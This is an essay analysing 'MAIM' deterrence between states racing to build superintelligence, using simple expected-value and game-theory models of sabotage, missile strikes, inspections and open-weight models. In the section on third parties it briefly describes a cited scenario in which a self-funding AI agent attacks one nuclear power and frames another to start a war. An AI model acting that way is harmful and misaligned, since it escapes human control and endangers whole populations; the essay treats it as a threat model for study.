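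Habit also makes inaction more likely. Delaney observes that governments already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI companies are far outside accepted behavior. To order such strikes, Chinese leaders would have to rethink their foreign and military policy, perhaps within months, and they might not do so in time even if the case for attacking was strong. But if the two countries were already at war over Taiwan, an attack on a data center would seem much less unusual.

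### When an attack is worth the risk

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. Let *q* be the probability, in the attacker's view, that the danger is real. Let *s* be the chance that an attack would avert it, *L* the loss this would avoid, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. The state attacks if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *s* is 0.4 and *C* is 10. The state attacks if it thinks the danger is more than 25 percent likely to be real. An alarm in the earlier false-alarm example had a 30 percent chance of being true, which would be enough to justify an attack here, although the project would probably be harmless.

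| Case | Chance of success (*s*) | Loss avoided (*L*) | Expected cost (*C*) | Attacks if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.4 | 100 | 10 | 25% |
| Less effective attack | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | Never attacks |
| More effective attack | 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Stronger retaliation | 0.4 | 100 | 20 | 50% |
| Very strong retaliation | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | Never attacks |
| Much greater danger | 0.4 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.5% |

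If an attack has only a 10 percent chance of success, the state won't attack even if it is certain of the danger. A rival that knows this has no reason to fear the threat, however determined the state sounds. Credibility therefore depends on the attack's chance of success as well as on the leaders' resolve.

Success here means averting the loss, which is less likely than hitting the target. A missile might destroy a data center and delay the project by only three months. If the state can't use those months to catch up or negotiate, it has probably gained very little. For most single attacks, a 10 percent chance of success therefore seems more realistic than 40 percent.

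Even a small risk of nuclear war can outweigh the benefits of attacking. If a state considers nuclear war ten times as bad as the loss it wants to avoid, a 1 percent chance of war accounts for the whole cost of 10 in the starting example. At 4 percent, the state would never attack. This is why vague nuclear threats can deter even if few people think anyone would carry them out. But a state that thinks superintelligence would be at least as bad as nuclear war should accept much weaker evidence before attacking, as the last row of the table shows.

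Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at disabling AI projects, partly so that rivals will believe their threats. But a state whose chance of success doubles from 40 to 80 percent will attack at half the previous level of suspicion. Its rival then has more reason to hold back, but also faces a greater risk of attack over a harmless project.

### What would make a rival stop

Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to the rival, the chance of an attack is 50 percent, and an attack would have a 40 percent chance of working. The project then has a 20 percent chance of being stopped, so its expected value is still 80. Unless building it costs more than that, the rival should go ahead, so the threat of denial alone does not deter it.

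If a punishment follows every attack, and an attack comes only half the time, the punishment must be worse than 160 to give the project a negative expected value. The table shows how the required punishment changes, excluding the cost of building the project.

| Chance an attack comes | Chance it works | Value of the project | Punishment must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 80 | 160 |
| 10% | 40% | 96 | 960 |
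| 90% | 40% | 64 | 71 |
| 50% | 90% | 55 | 110 |
| 90% | 90% | 19 | 21 |

Denial works well only if an attack is very likely to come and very likely to succeed. If both chances are 90 percent, a project that costs 20 to build is no longer worth starting. Repeated attacks might bring the chance of success close to that level. Three independent attempts, each with a 40 percent chance, would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But the rival would learn from each attempt and might retaliate before the next.

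A punishment of 160 is worse than losing the whole prize. If the prize is dominance over other countries, few punishments short of destroying cities would be that bad, and threats that severe are the least credible. Carrying out the punishment would also badly harm the attacker, and it would not stop a project that had already survived the attack.

These numbers depend on leaders weighing gains and losses equally and on holding back being worth nothing. If leaders care twice as much about a loss as about an equal gain, a punishment of 80 is enough. If the rival expects someone else to build superintelligence first, holding back may be worth −20, and the punishment has to exceed 200. If it can expect a share of a joint project's benefits worth 40, a punishment of just over 80 is enough. Offering such a share can therefore halve the necessary threat, even if no one becomes more willing to start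 a war.

### Showing resolve by degrees

A state can also make its threats more believable by carrying out small ones. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without doing much afterward, so the United States might mistake a serious threat for another bluff. Escalating gradually could show that China was serious and leave time for talks before the damage became severe. Brundage similarly argues, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that a range of responses with clear triggers makes enforcement more credible. He wants the triggers to be breaches of defined safety and security standards, which distinguishes such threats from a strike by a government that simply fears its rival.

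Suppose China ruins an American training run and privately tells Washington why. The company recovers in three weeks and fixes the vulnerability. Washington has learned that China objects, but also that Chinese hackers couldn't do much harm. China then cuts the power to a large data center. This time the public notices, and the president comes under pressure to respond, perhaps by doing the same to a Chinese data center. If that happens, each government will have openly damaged the other's property without stopping the other's project. They can then negotiate, or one of them can launch missiles.

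Small attacks can also look like reluctance. From 1965 to 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam with gradually increasing intensity, hoping to persuade its leaders to stop supporting the war in the South. The North Vietnamese spread out their supplies, built up their air defenses and kept fighting. AI developers could adapt similarly by improving their security and moving work to other sites after each attack.

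Whether the target gives in depends partly on how it can explain the decision. Delaney thinks most Americans would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but that supporters of confrontation could portray a halt as surrender. A president could avoid this by saying the United States was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. China could help by limiting its own AI projects. Delaney expects that Washington would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

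States may do better to begin with measures short of sabotage. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a formal model of shifts in power, finds that a declining state can use limited containment to learn what a rising state wants. Containment gives a hostile state less reason to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions and the declining state has less reason to start a preventive war. If China were losing an AI race, it might restrict exports of materials that chip factories need, then watch how Washington responded. This would be slow and hurt Chinese exporters, but it would not destroy anything.

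### When defenses leave only missiles

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that some leaders may contemplate striking data centers if milder measures fail. Better cybersecurity could make those measures less likely to work, and so push a frightened government toward missile strikes.

The model of the attacker's choice shows when this would happen. Suppose a state can launch the missile strike from the starting example, with a 40 percent chance of success and an expected cost of 10, or try covert sabotage, with a 15 percent chance of success and an expected cost of 1. It chooses the option with the higher expected value, or does nothing if neither is worthwhile. Now suppose the rival improves its cybersecurity until sabotage is useless.

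| Belief that the danger is real | If sabotage can work | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7% | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 7% to 25% | Sabotage | Does nothing |
| 25% to 36% | Sabotage | Missile strike |
| Above 36% | Missile strike | Missile strike |

Better cybersecurity prevents an attack when suspicion is fairly low, but when suspicion is between 25 and 36 percent, as in the 30 percent alarm, it leads a government to launch a missile strike instead of sabotage. Whether this makes war more likely depends on how often governments are that suspicious. Better cybersecurity would probably make everyone safer in quiet times, but it could make a missile strike more likely in a crisis.

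If the rival also protects its project against missiles, so that a strike has only a 10 percent chance of success, the state won't attack, however suspicious it is. The most dangerous time may therefore come after a company has protected itself against hacking but before it has spread out its chips. Delaney's suggestion that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of security would avoid this stage but leave the company open to theft and sabotage in the meantime. A company could instead protect itself against both kinds of attack at about the same pace, although software is much quicker to improve than buildings.

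### The pressure to act early

A government with weak evidence would usually do better to wait for more. Suppose the state with the 30 percent alarm could wait a month and find out for certain whether the danger was real. An immediate missile strike has an expected value of 2. If a strike would work just as well in a month, waiting has an expected value of 9, because the state would suffer the harms of attacking only if the danger turned out to be real.

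But if the rival is spreading out its chips, and a strike in a month would have only a 15 percent chance of success, waiting is worth 1.5. The state then does better to attack at once on evidence that is probably wrong. An intelligence recursion could have the same effect, since every month of waiting might bring the project closer to a system that could block an attack. Rivals could reduce this pressure by pausing suspicious work while they talked.

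A rising state's promise not to exploit its future strength may not reduce a declining state's incentive to strike first. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer such a promise to a costly war, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state may therefore decide to fight while it still can.

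In one respect, AI projects create less pressure to strike first than nuclear missiles do. Destroying an enemy's missiles reduces the damage it can do in return, but destroying its data centers leaves all of its missiles in place, so a state gains little protection by attacking them a few minutes or days before the enemy attacks. This could change if armed forces came to rely on AI systems in those data centers to find targets or break into networks, because destroying the data centers would then weaken the enemy's response.

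A government with secret access to a rival's networks has a different reason to strike early. If it expects the rival to search those networks during a crisis, it may use its access before losing it. An intrusion could also cause alarm far beyond AI. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that disabling a country's nuclear communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would then have to attack physically or overthrow the government. A country that found intruders in those systems might reasonably think a larger attack was imminent.

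Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely even if AGI makes one look more promising, because leaders would rarely gain enough to justify the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. He also sees a calming effect if each side suspects that the other has broken into its military systems, because neither can then be confident that a complicated attack will work. A state that could remove all the intruders from its own systems and disable its rival's systems would not have that reason for caution.

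### Formal models and games

Political scientists have studied similar problems with formal models of preventive war. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine large, fast shifts in power caused by a state's own military investments. A bid for superintelligence might cause such a shift. If rivals can see the investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investments and peace prevails. If they can't, a state may be tempted to build its new power in secret, so that rivals find out too late to prevent it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack even without conclusive evidence.

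This result is perhaps the best formal support for MAIM, and also a serious warning about it. The threat works if states can see one another's projects clearly. Governments can easily see a data center but not an intelligence recursion inside it, so they could end up in the model's dangerous case, where visibility is poor. The result implies that inspections are more valuable than additional weapons, because more effective weapons would also lead a suspicious government to attack on weaker evidence.

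*Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) concludes that less likely but more extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. In the simple model above, a state has the same reason to attack whether it faces a 30 percent chance of losing 100 or a 3 percent chance of losing 1,000. If this finding applies to AI, the less likely but larger loss would be more dangerous. Governments might therefore be at risk of war over superintelligence even if they doubt it is coming.

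*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage between the United States and China. In a game played once, both countries would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each of two rival countries' economies would grow by 10 if neither sabotaged the other. Sabotage reduces the saboteur's growth by 1 and the victim's by 4. Each country also wants its rival to grow less, so its score is its own growth minus half its rival's.

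| What a country does | Its score if the rival cooperates | Its score if the rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 5 | 1.5 |
| Sabotages | 6 | 2.5 |

Each country is better off sabotaging whether or not its rival does, so both sabotage and score 2.5 instead of 5. If each cared less than a quarter as much about its rival's growth as about its own, neither would sabotage.

The threat of sabotage deters a country from racing to build AGI only if holding back would spare it from attack. If its rival will sabotage it anyway, it might as well race. Root's result therefore supports the prediction that states will sabotage one another's AI projects, but not the hope that the threat of sabotage will deter them from starting.

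Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough. Each makes competition and instability worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes cumulative risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

In their prisoner's dilemma report, Abraham and colleagues model two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated pace of AGI development. If AGI doesn't arrive in one round, they choose again in the next. Under a strategy called "grim trigger", both keep to the normal pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Because the choice repeats, the fear of losing future cooperation can stop a country from racing.

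The threat of retaliation in later rounds gets weaker as AGI gets closer. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, that winning is worth 80 more than coming second, and that acceleration by either country adds dangers that reduce each country's payoff by 10. In each round without AGI, a country gets 5 if both keep to the normal pace, 3 if both accelerate, and 6 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, both countries do better to keep to the normal pace. If the chance is 50 percent, each does better to accelerate at once, because there may be no later rounds in which the other can retaliate.

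Sabotage could punish a cheater sooner than a renewed race could, which is a point in favor of MAIM. But Abraham and colleagues' model leaves out attacks between countries, and it assumes that each country can tell when the other has accelerated. The model can show why the threat of a renewed race might fail, but not whether sabotage would work better.

Games with human players give a little evidence about how people would behave. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a board game that typically has four teams representing governments, such as those of China and the United States, and other teams representing companies. Government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

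That is some evidence against the view that nobody would ever attack. But players learn the rules in an afternoon and don't have decades of habit, allies or nuclear plans to overcome, so the game may leave out much of a real government's reluctance to attack.

### The chance that threats would slow AI

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gets his 25 percent chance of a delay of six months or more by multiplying three estimates. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose its power, 60 percent that it would then attack effectively, and 60 percent that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war.

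The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China would attack effectively and the United States would refuse to back down. In Delaney's estimate, these cases make up 40 percent of effective Chinese attacks. Not all of them would end in a major war, but they are a serious concern for any regime that relies on American restraint.

Delaney calls his three judgments "largely independent", but they affect one another. He acknowledges that China is less likely to attack if it expects strong American retaliation. Multiplying the percentages is still correct if each one already takes the earlier steps into account. If he estimated each one separately, the true figure could be quite different.

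Suppose AI projects are equally likely to be easy or hard to sabotage. If they are easy, China has a 90 percent chance of attacking effectively and the United States a 90 percent chance of backing down. If they are hard, both chances are 30 percent. Each chance still averages 60 percent, but the chance of the whole sequence rises to about 32 percent.

The connection could also work the other way, because an attack severe enough to cause a long delay might make Americans angrier and less willing to give in. If China has a 90 percent chance of attacking effectively in the cases where the United States has only a 30 percent chance of backing down, and the reverse in the others, the total falls to about 19 percent. Delaney's figure of 25 percent is reasonable as a rough guess, but changing how the judgments are connected, without changing the judgments themselves, gives a range of 19 to 32 percent.

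Delaney's figure also leaves out any slowdown that threats alone might cause. If American leaders thought that China would attack and that they would have to back down, they might decide not to race in the first place. Supporters of deterrence hope for this outcome, but it would require American leaders to be far more certain about China's intentions than Delaney is.

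## Deterrence among more than two powers

Delaney's estimate involves one attacker and one target, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not limit MAIM to two states. They write that a state can expect to lose its AI project if "any" rival thinks it poses an unacceptable risk. Every state capable of an attack therefore has a kind of veto, so reassuring China is not enough if Russia is still alarmed.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defends a model with only two states because so few places have the computing power and talent that superintelligence requires. That is a good reason to assume only two builders, but not only two attackers, since a team of hackers costs far less than a frontier AI project. The number of builders could also grow. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers it plausible that the United States and China could agree on restraint and each bring in its allies. But if AI development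 spreads, or fewer countries side clearly with either power, the two will have to satisfy more governments.

### Many watchers

If five governments independently watch a harmless project, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a dangerous one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a project in one of them has eight nuclear-armed watchers.

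| Number of watchers | Chance of a false alarm if each errs 10% of the time | If each errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 15% |

Some governments will be more prone to false alarms than others. If four have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a fifth has a 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43 percent. It would still be 30 percent if the first four never made a mistake, but it would fall to 23 percent if the fifth became as accurate as the others. The owner of the project would therefore gain most by giving better information to the government with the worst intelligence, which may be the one it trusts least.

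The most frightened government matters as much as the least accurate one, because it will attack on the weakest evidence. If four governments would attack only when they were at least 40 percent sure of the danger, and a fifth would attack at 5 percent, the owner has to keep the fifth less than 5 percent sure to avoid an attack.

If no government attacked until two of the five had raised the alarm, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall from 41 percent to 8 percent. If each government detects 80 percent of dangerous projects, at least two of the five would still detect 99 percent of them. But a government that thinks its survival is at stake may not wait for others to agree, and rivals may be unwilling to reveal what their spies have found.

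Having several rivals also makes the threat stronger. If each of five rivals has an independent 30 percent chance of disabling a dangerous project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent. Deterrence by denial requires odds like that, which a single rival may not be able to provide.

### Leaving the attack to someone else

Those odds assume that all five try. But each state has a reason to leave it to another, because stopping a dangerous project makes the others safer too, while only the attacker risks retaliation. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

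Suppose that each watcher gains 100 if the project is stopped, that an attack always works, and that the attacker gives up 25 to carry it out. A single watcher would certainly attack. If two watchers can't coordinate, each does best to attack with probability 75 percent, and the chance that neither attacks is 6 percent. With five, each attacks with probability only 29 percent, and the chance that nobody attacks rises to 18 percent.

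*The Closing Window* suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce limits on others. This is less reassuring when several states could enforce the limits, because each can be worried and still hope that another will act. The state with the most to lose may act first, as Israel did when it bombed Syria's reactor after President Bush had declined to.

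A large group of governments could therefore be too quick to attack a harmless project and too slow to stop a dangerous one. A government that mistakes a harmless project for a threat may be the only one to do so, so it can't count on anyone else to act. When a project is obviously dangerous, all the governments see the threat, and each can wait for another to stop it.

More possible attackers also make it harder to know whom to blame. Suppose investigators find evidence pointing to China that would turn up 80 percent of the time if China was responsible and 10 percent of the time if someone else was. If China and Russia were the only suspects and initially equally likely, the probability that China did it is 89 percent. With five equally likely suspects, it is 67 percent, so retaliating against China would be a mistake one time in three.

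Sabotage may deter even if the victim can't tell who did it, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. But the victim has to know who did it to retaliate against the right country, and a saboteur who expects someone else to be blamed has less to fear.

A third party might want the two largest powers to fight. Nuclear strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war between two nuclear-armed states that a third party sets off. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents that earn enough money to pay for their own computing. If two nuclear powers began regulating the data centers such an agent relied on, it might attack one and make the other look responsible. Panda presents this scenario as a problem for theorists to consider, not a forecast, but a human government could use the same tactic today.

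### Russia

Both sides of this debate worry about Russia as a third power. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it has no other way to compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might start a preventive war as a last resort.

The United States could not deter Russia from sabotaging American AI projects by threatening to sabotage Russian training runs in return, because Russia has no leading AI project to lose. It would have to threaten something else, such as power stations or banks, and attacks on those are at the top of the escalation ladder. Russia also depends more than China does on nuclear weapons for its status as a great power, because its economy is much smaller. It would lose nearly all of that status if an AI system could neutralize those weapons.

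Russia has the means to do some harm. In December 2015 its hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, though Ukrainian engineers restored it within about six hours. In 2020 its intelligence service got into American government agencies through an update to widely used software made by SolarWinds. Russia has shown that it can get into well-defended networks, but that is easier than keeping a determined developer from rebuilding.

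Preventive war seems the least likely choice, because Russia would risk its own destruction to delay American projects. It would do better to sabotage them in secret while suspicion fell on China, or to let China take the risk.

Russia would also be difficult to include in an agreement. The United States and China could each slow down in return for the other doing so, but Russia has no comparable project to slow. The two countries might have to offer Russia access to AI systems or a share of the benefits, and Russia could demand a lot if they believed it would otherwise attack.

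### Companies

In the United States, private companies decide how fast to develop AI. A Chinese threat against the US government can slow them only if the government is able and willing to order them to slow down.

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could restrict foreign access to AI models. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 that it needed a license to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes this as the first known use of American export controls for such a purpose. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later, according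 to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), though Anthropic could at first release Mythos 5 only to American organizations.

MAIM is meant to stop companies from building new models, whereas the order restricted access to finished ones and did not directly prevent a company from training another at home. But a similar rule could keep foreign researchers away from unreleased models. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, so such a rule would slow a project considerably without an outright ban on training.

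A rival also needs to know that a restriction will last. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that President Trump's June executive order on AI relies on broad presidential discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The administration had still not published the resulting framework in October, and Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A president with this much discretion can respond quickly to a threat but can also quickly reverse the decision once the danger has passed, so Beijing would have more reason to trust a published law.

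A foreign state could instead threaten the companies directly. In spring 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as military targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42. Quartz quoted them as saying, "From now on, for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed." IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reports that the Guards told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometer to evacuate.

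This was a poor test of whether threats can stop AI development, because Iran was demanding an end to assassinations, which the companies did not control. Still, G42 said months later that it was going ahead with its AI campus.

Barnett and Scher ask whether governments have sabotaged private companies before. The American government says North Korea did so in 2014, when hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures over a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. After the hackers threatened cinemas, the large chains refused to show the film and Sony canceled its release. President Obama called the cancellation a mistake, and within days Sony released the film online and in independent cinemas. A company may give in more easily than a government, but its government can then press it to reverse its decision.

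An AI company would also have far more at stake than a single film. If a data center costs $38 billion and has a 5 percent chance of being destroyed each year, the expected loss is $1.9 billion a year. A company that hopes to dominate a huge industry might accept that loss. It would worry more if its engineers started to resign or lenders demanded insurance against acts of war. Threats to cut off access to the Chinese market would have little effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither offers its services in China.

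### Host countries and Taiwan

A country that hosts a foreign power's data centers makes some of that power's enemies its own. The Straits Times reported that the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made hosting such sites a test of loyalty and then used the sites for its own military.

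Governments that host these data centers may not know what the centers are used for. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks. An Iranian news agency said Iran had struck Amazon's site in Bahrain to find out how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment, and nobody has established whether the strikes affected any American military computing. Hosts also can't control American foreign policy, which Iran's threat against the Stargate campus depended on.

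Under MAIM, these sites would be tempting targets. A rival could damage an American project by bombing a data center in the Gulf, with less risk of nuclear retaliation than if it bombed one in Virginia. It could also threaten the host country to make it cut off the power. That might work better than threatening the developer, because the host earns money from the site but would not control a superintelligence trained there. A sensible host would ask for a firm promise of American protection before building, and perhaps for the right to inspect what its tenants are doing.

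Taiwan has a different problem, because nearly every leading AI project depends on its chip factories. If a company whose computing power was tripling every year stopped receiving chips, it would have a third of the computing power it had expected after a year. Stopping Taiwan's production could therefore slow American AI without an attack on the United States, though existing data centers would keep running.

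Hendrycks and colleagues think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would harm Western AI much more than China's, and they note that many analysts see at least a 10 percent chance of one within a decade. Many people in Taiwan hope that the world's need for its chips protects the island. But the chip factories are worth less to China if export controls keep it from getting their best chips, and a Chinese government that feared American superintelligence might prefer that the factories stop production.

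Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to make more advanced chips at home. This would protect the United States from the loss of Taiwan, but it would give Americans less reason to defend the island. Taiwan would have little say in any bargain over chips, because most governments do not recognize it as a state.

### Models that anyone can download

Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that nobody can recall a model after publication, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. It also observes that open-weight models are rapidly catching up with closed ones. A state can bomb the developer's data center after a model is published, but thousands of other people will already have copies.

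Open-weight models could make deterrence less necessary. If every government can download a model nearly as good as the best, each has less to fear from the leader. Russia would benefit most, because it could use Chinese open-weight models without stealing anything. AI Futures Project relies on similar reasoning when it proposes that companies publish all their research.

It could also put dangerous systems in the hands of people whom no threat would deter. Barnett and Scher expect companies to release highly capable models openly if governments regulate lightly, and warn that the threat of retaliation would do little to deter a suicide terrorist. Countries would then need a defense against each new weapon, and there may be none against engineered diseases.

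The second effect seems likely to be larger, because the two uses require different numbers of chips. A government has to run huge numbers of copies to match a superpower, so free weights are not enough if it has few chips, whereas a terrorist may need only one copy. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a standard server with eight H100s. Those chips would cost roughly $240,000. Even MIRI's draft agreement, the strictest of the proposals, would leave a server of that size unmonitored.

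Hendrycks and colleagues would use deterrence to restrain what powerful states intend to do. They do not expect threats to work on terrorists and small rogue states, so they would limit those groups' capabilities by controlling advanced chips. Sellers would need licenses that recorded each buyer and any later transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the owners said. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal travel times, and stop working if it had crossed a border without permission or failed to get regular authorization.

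Companies would protect model weights from terrorists and from employees who want to publish them on principle. States would also agree never to release models with the skills of an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues consider public release potentially far worse than theft by a rival superpower, which can at least be deterred by the threat of retaliation. They cite American help in securing Russia's nuclear material after the Soviet collapse as a precedent for cooperating with China on this.

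Chip controls would help keep a rogue group from training its own powerful model, but the single-server example suggests they would do little once someone else had published one. The agreement on releases therefore matters most, and governments would have to reach it before a company published such a model.

Washington may find restricting open-weight models harder than shutting down Claude was. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little legal room to regulate these models. The government has even less control over Chinese developers, who publish many of the best ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions over Chinese models are "on the table", but Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations have warned against broad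 restrictions on open models.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution. They expect it to give governments time to strengthen critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Mazarr recommends similar measures for other reasons.

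## Moving from threats to verified limits

MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation" because states that fear sabotage would accept limits and inspections to avoid it.

### How fear could lead to a deal

Suppose China suspects that an American data center is running an intelligence recursion, and threatens to disable it. If the center is only serving customers, the United States can protect it by letting Chinese inspectors in. China has the same reason to admit American inspectors, because its own projects are vulnerable. The two countries then agree on a limit, inspectors watch for violations, and the hackers who made the threats believable remain ready to stop either country if it cheats.

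This argument is strongest on enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. They also doubt that governments would hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage would give them one.

Fear of sabotage leads to a deal only if inspections make sabotage less likely. Suppose a developer would lose 5 units of value to delays and leaked secrets if it were inspected, and 40 if it were sabotaged. It should accept inspections if they reduce the chance of sabotage by more than 12.5 percentage points. Inspections won't do that if the rival would attack even a harmless project to get ahead. They could even make sabotage more likely if the inspectors learned where to strike.

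A threatened government may also choose secrecy. Iraq hid and scattered its nuclear work after Israel bombed Osirak, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites bombed in 2025. Both were reacting to actual attacks, so threats alone might have a milder effect. A company can't hide a gigawatt data center, but it can stop publishing its methods and results, which rivals already find hardest to observe.

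### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why rivals so often fail to agree on limits that would save both money. In its model, one state monitors another that might secretly arm. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

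Leaving aside the discount for future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects it if it hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which the cheater loses when the deal collapses. *G* is how much better success is for the cheater than being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

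Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *λ* is 10 percent. Monitoring then has to catch at least 33 percent of violations. If faster AI research raises *λ* to 15 percent, it has to catch at least 59 percent. Suppose also that inspections thorough enough to catch half of violations would show the inspecting state how to wreck the project, and that it would then prefer to do so. A deal is then possible when *λ* is 10 percent, but not when it is 15 percent.

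Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, states could always reach some deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could look as closely as they needed to. Poor visibility therefore leads to war only when states can't trust each other not to exploit what closer inspections would reveal.

Iraq shows how this can go wrong. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s, even after suspending its weapons programs, because it thought the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The suspicion had some basis, since American officials acknowledged in January 1999 that American spies had worked undercover on the UN inspection teams. The obstruction kept inspectors from reassuring the world, which contributed to the 2003 war.

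Rivals have had more success limiting weapons they could count without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited construction of large warships, which spies could follow, but did not limit armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor by itself.

MAIM could ease or worsen this trade-off. If China can already find and disable American data centers, a Chinese inspector would learn little that helps China attack, so admitting one is fairly safe. This is perhaps the best argument for leaving data centers exposed. But MAIM also encourages states to improve their tools for sabotage, which makes it more useful for an inspector to learn details such as the model of a cooling controller or the name of an engineer in debt. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller similarly warns that transparency can make a rival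 less suspicious but also better able to attack.

The model also gives a reason to start with generous limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a skilled nuclear state to 100 warheads takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less when 100 are allowed. Similarly, governments could watch for enormous new data centers by satellite, but they would have to go inside buildings to enforce a ban on unmonitored groups of more than 16 H100s, which MIRI's proposed halt includes.

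### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 weapon technologies to see which ones states had managed to limit. They found that success depends on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
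| Military use is easy to recognize | Long-range missiles: states have many ways to check | Warships and aircraft: states check from a distance or with limited access |
| Military use is hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyberweapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Inspectors there would have to look closely to catch cheating, but they would also see a great deal else.

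Their chapter for Kreps and colleagues puts AI in the dead zone and rejects proposals for an AI version of the IAEA. A nuclear inspector at a power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but checking an AI model might require access to its algorithms, training data and uses, which could expose military and commercial secrets.

This objection is strong against any rule about what AI is used for, but weaker against limits on training or chips, which would apply to armies and companies alike. Inspectors would only have to determine how much computation went into a model, not whether it was a weapon. They might still see secrets, because one data center may serve a bank, an army and an AI developer.

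Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI easier to recognize. Its members might run military systems on separate hardware or isolated networks, or give them watermarks that others could verify. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as better prices from governments and access to markets that would otherwise exclude them. This could make future arms control easier, but it would do little about a destabilizing AI project, because a civilian company is the most likely to run an intelligence recursion.

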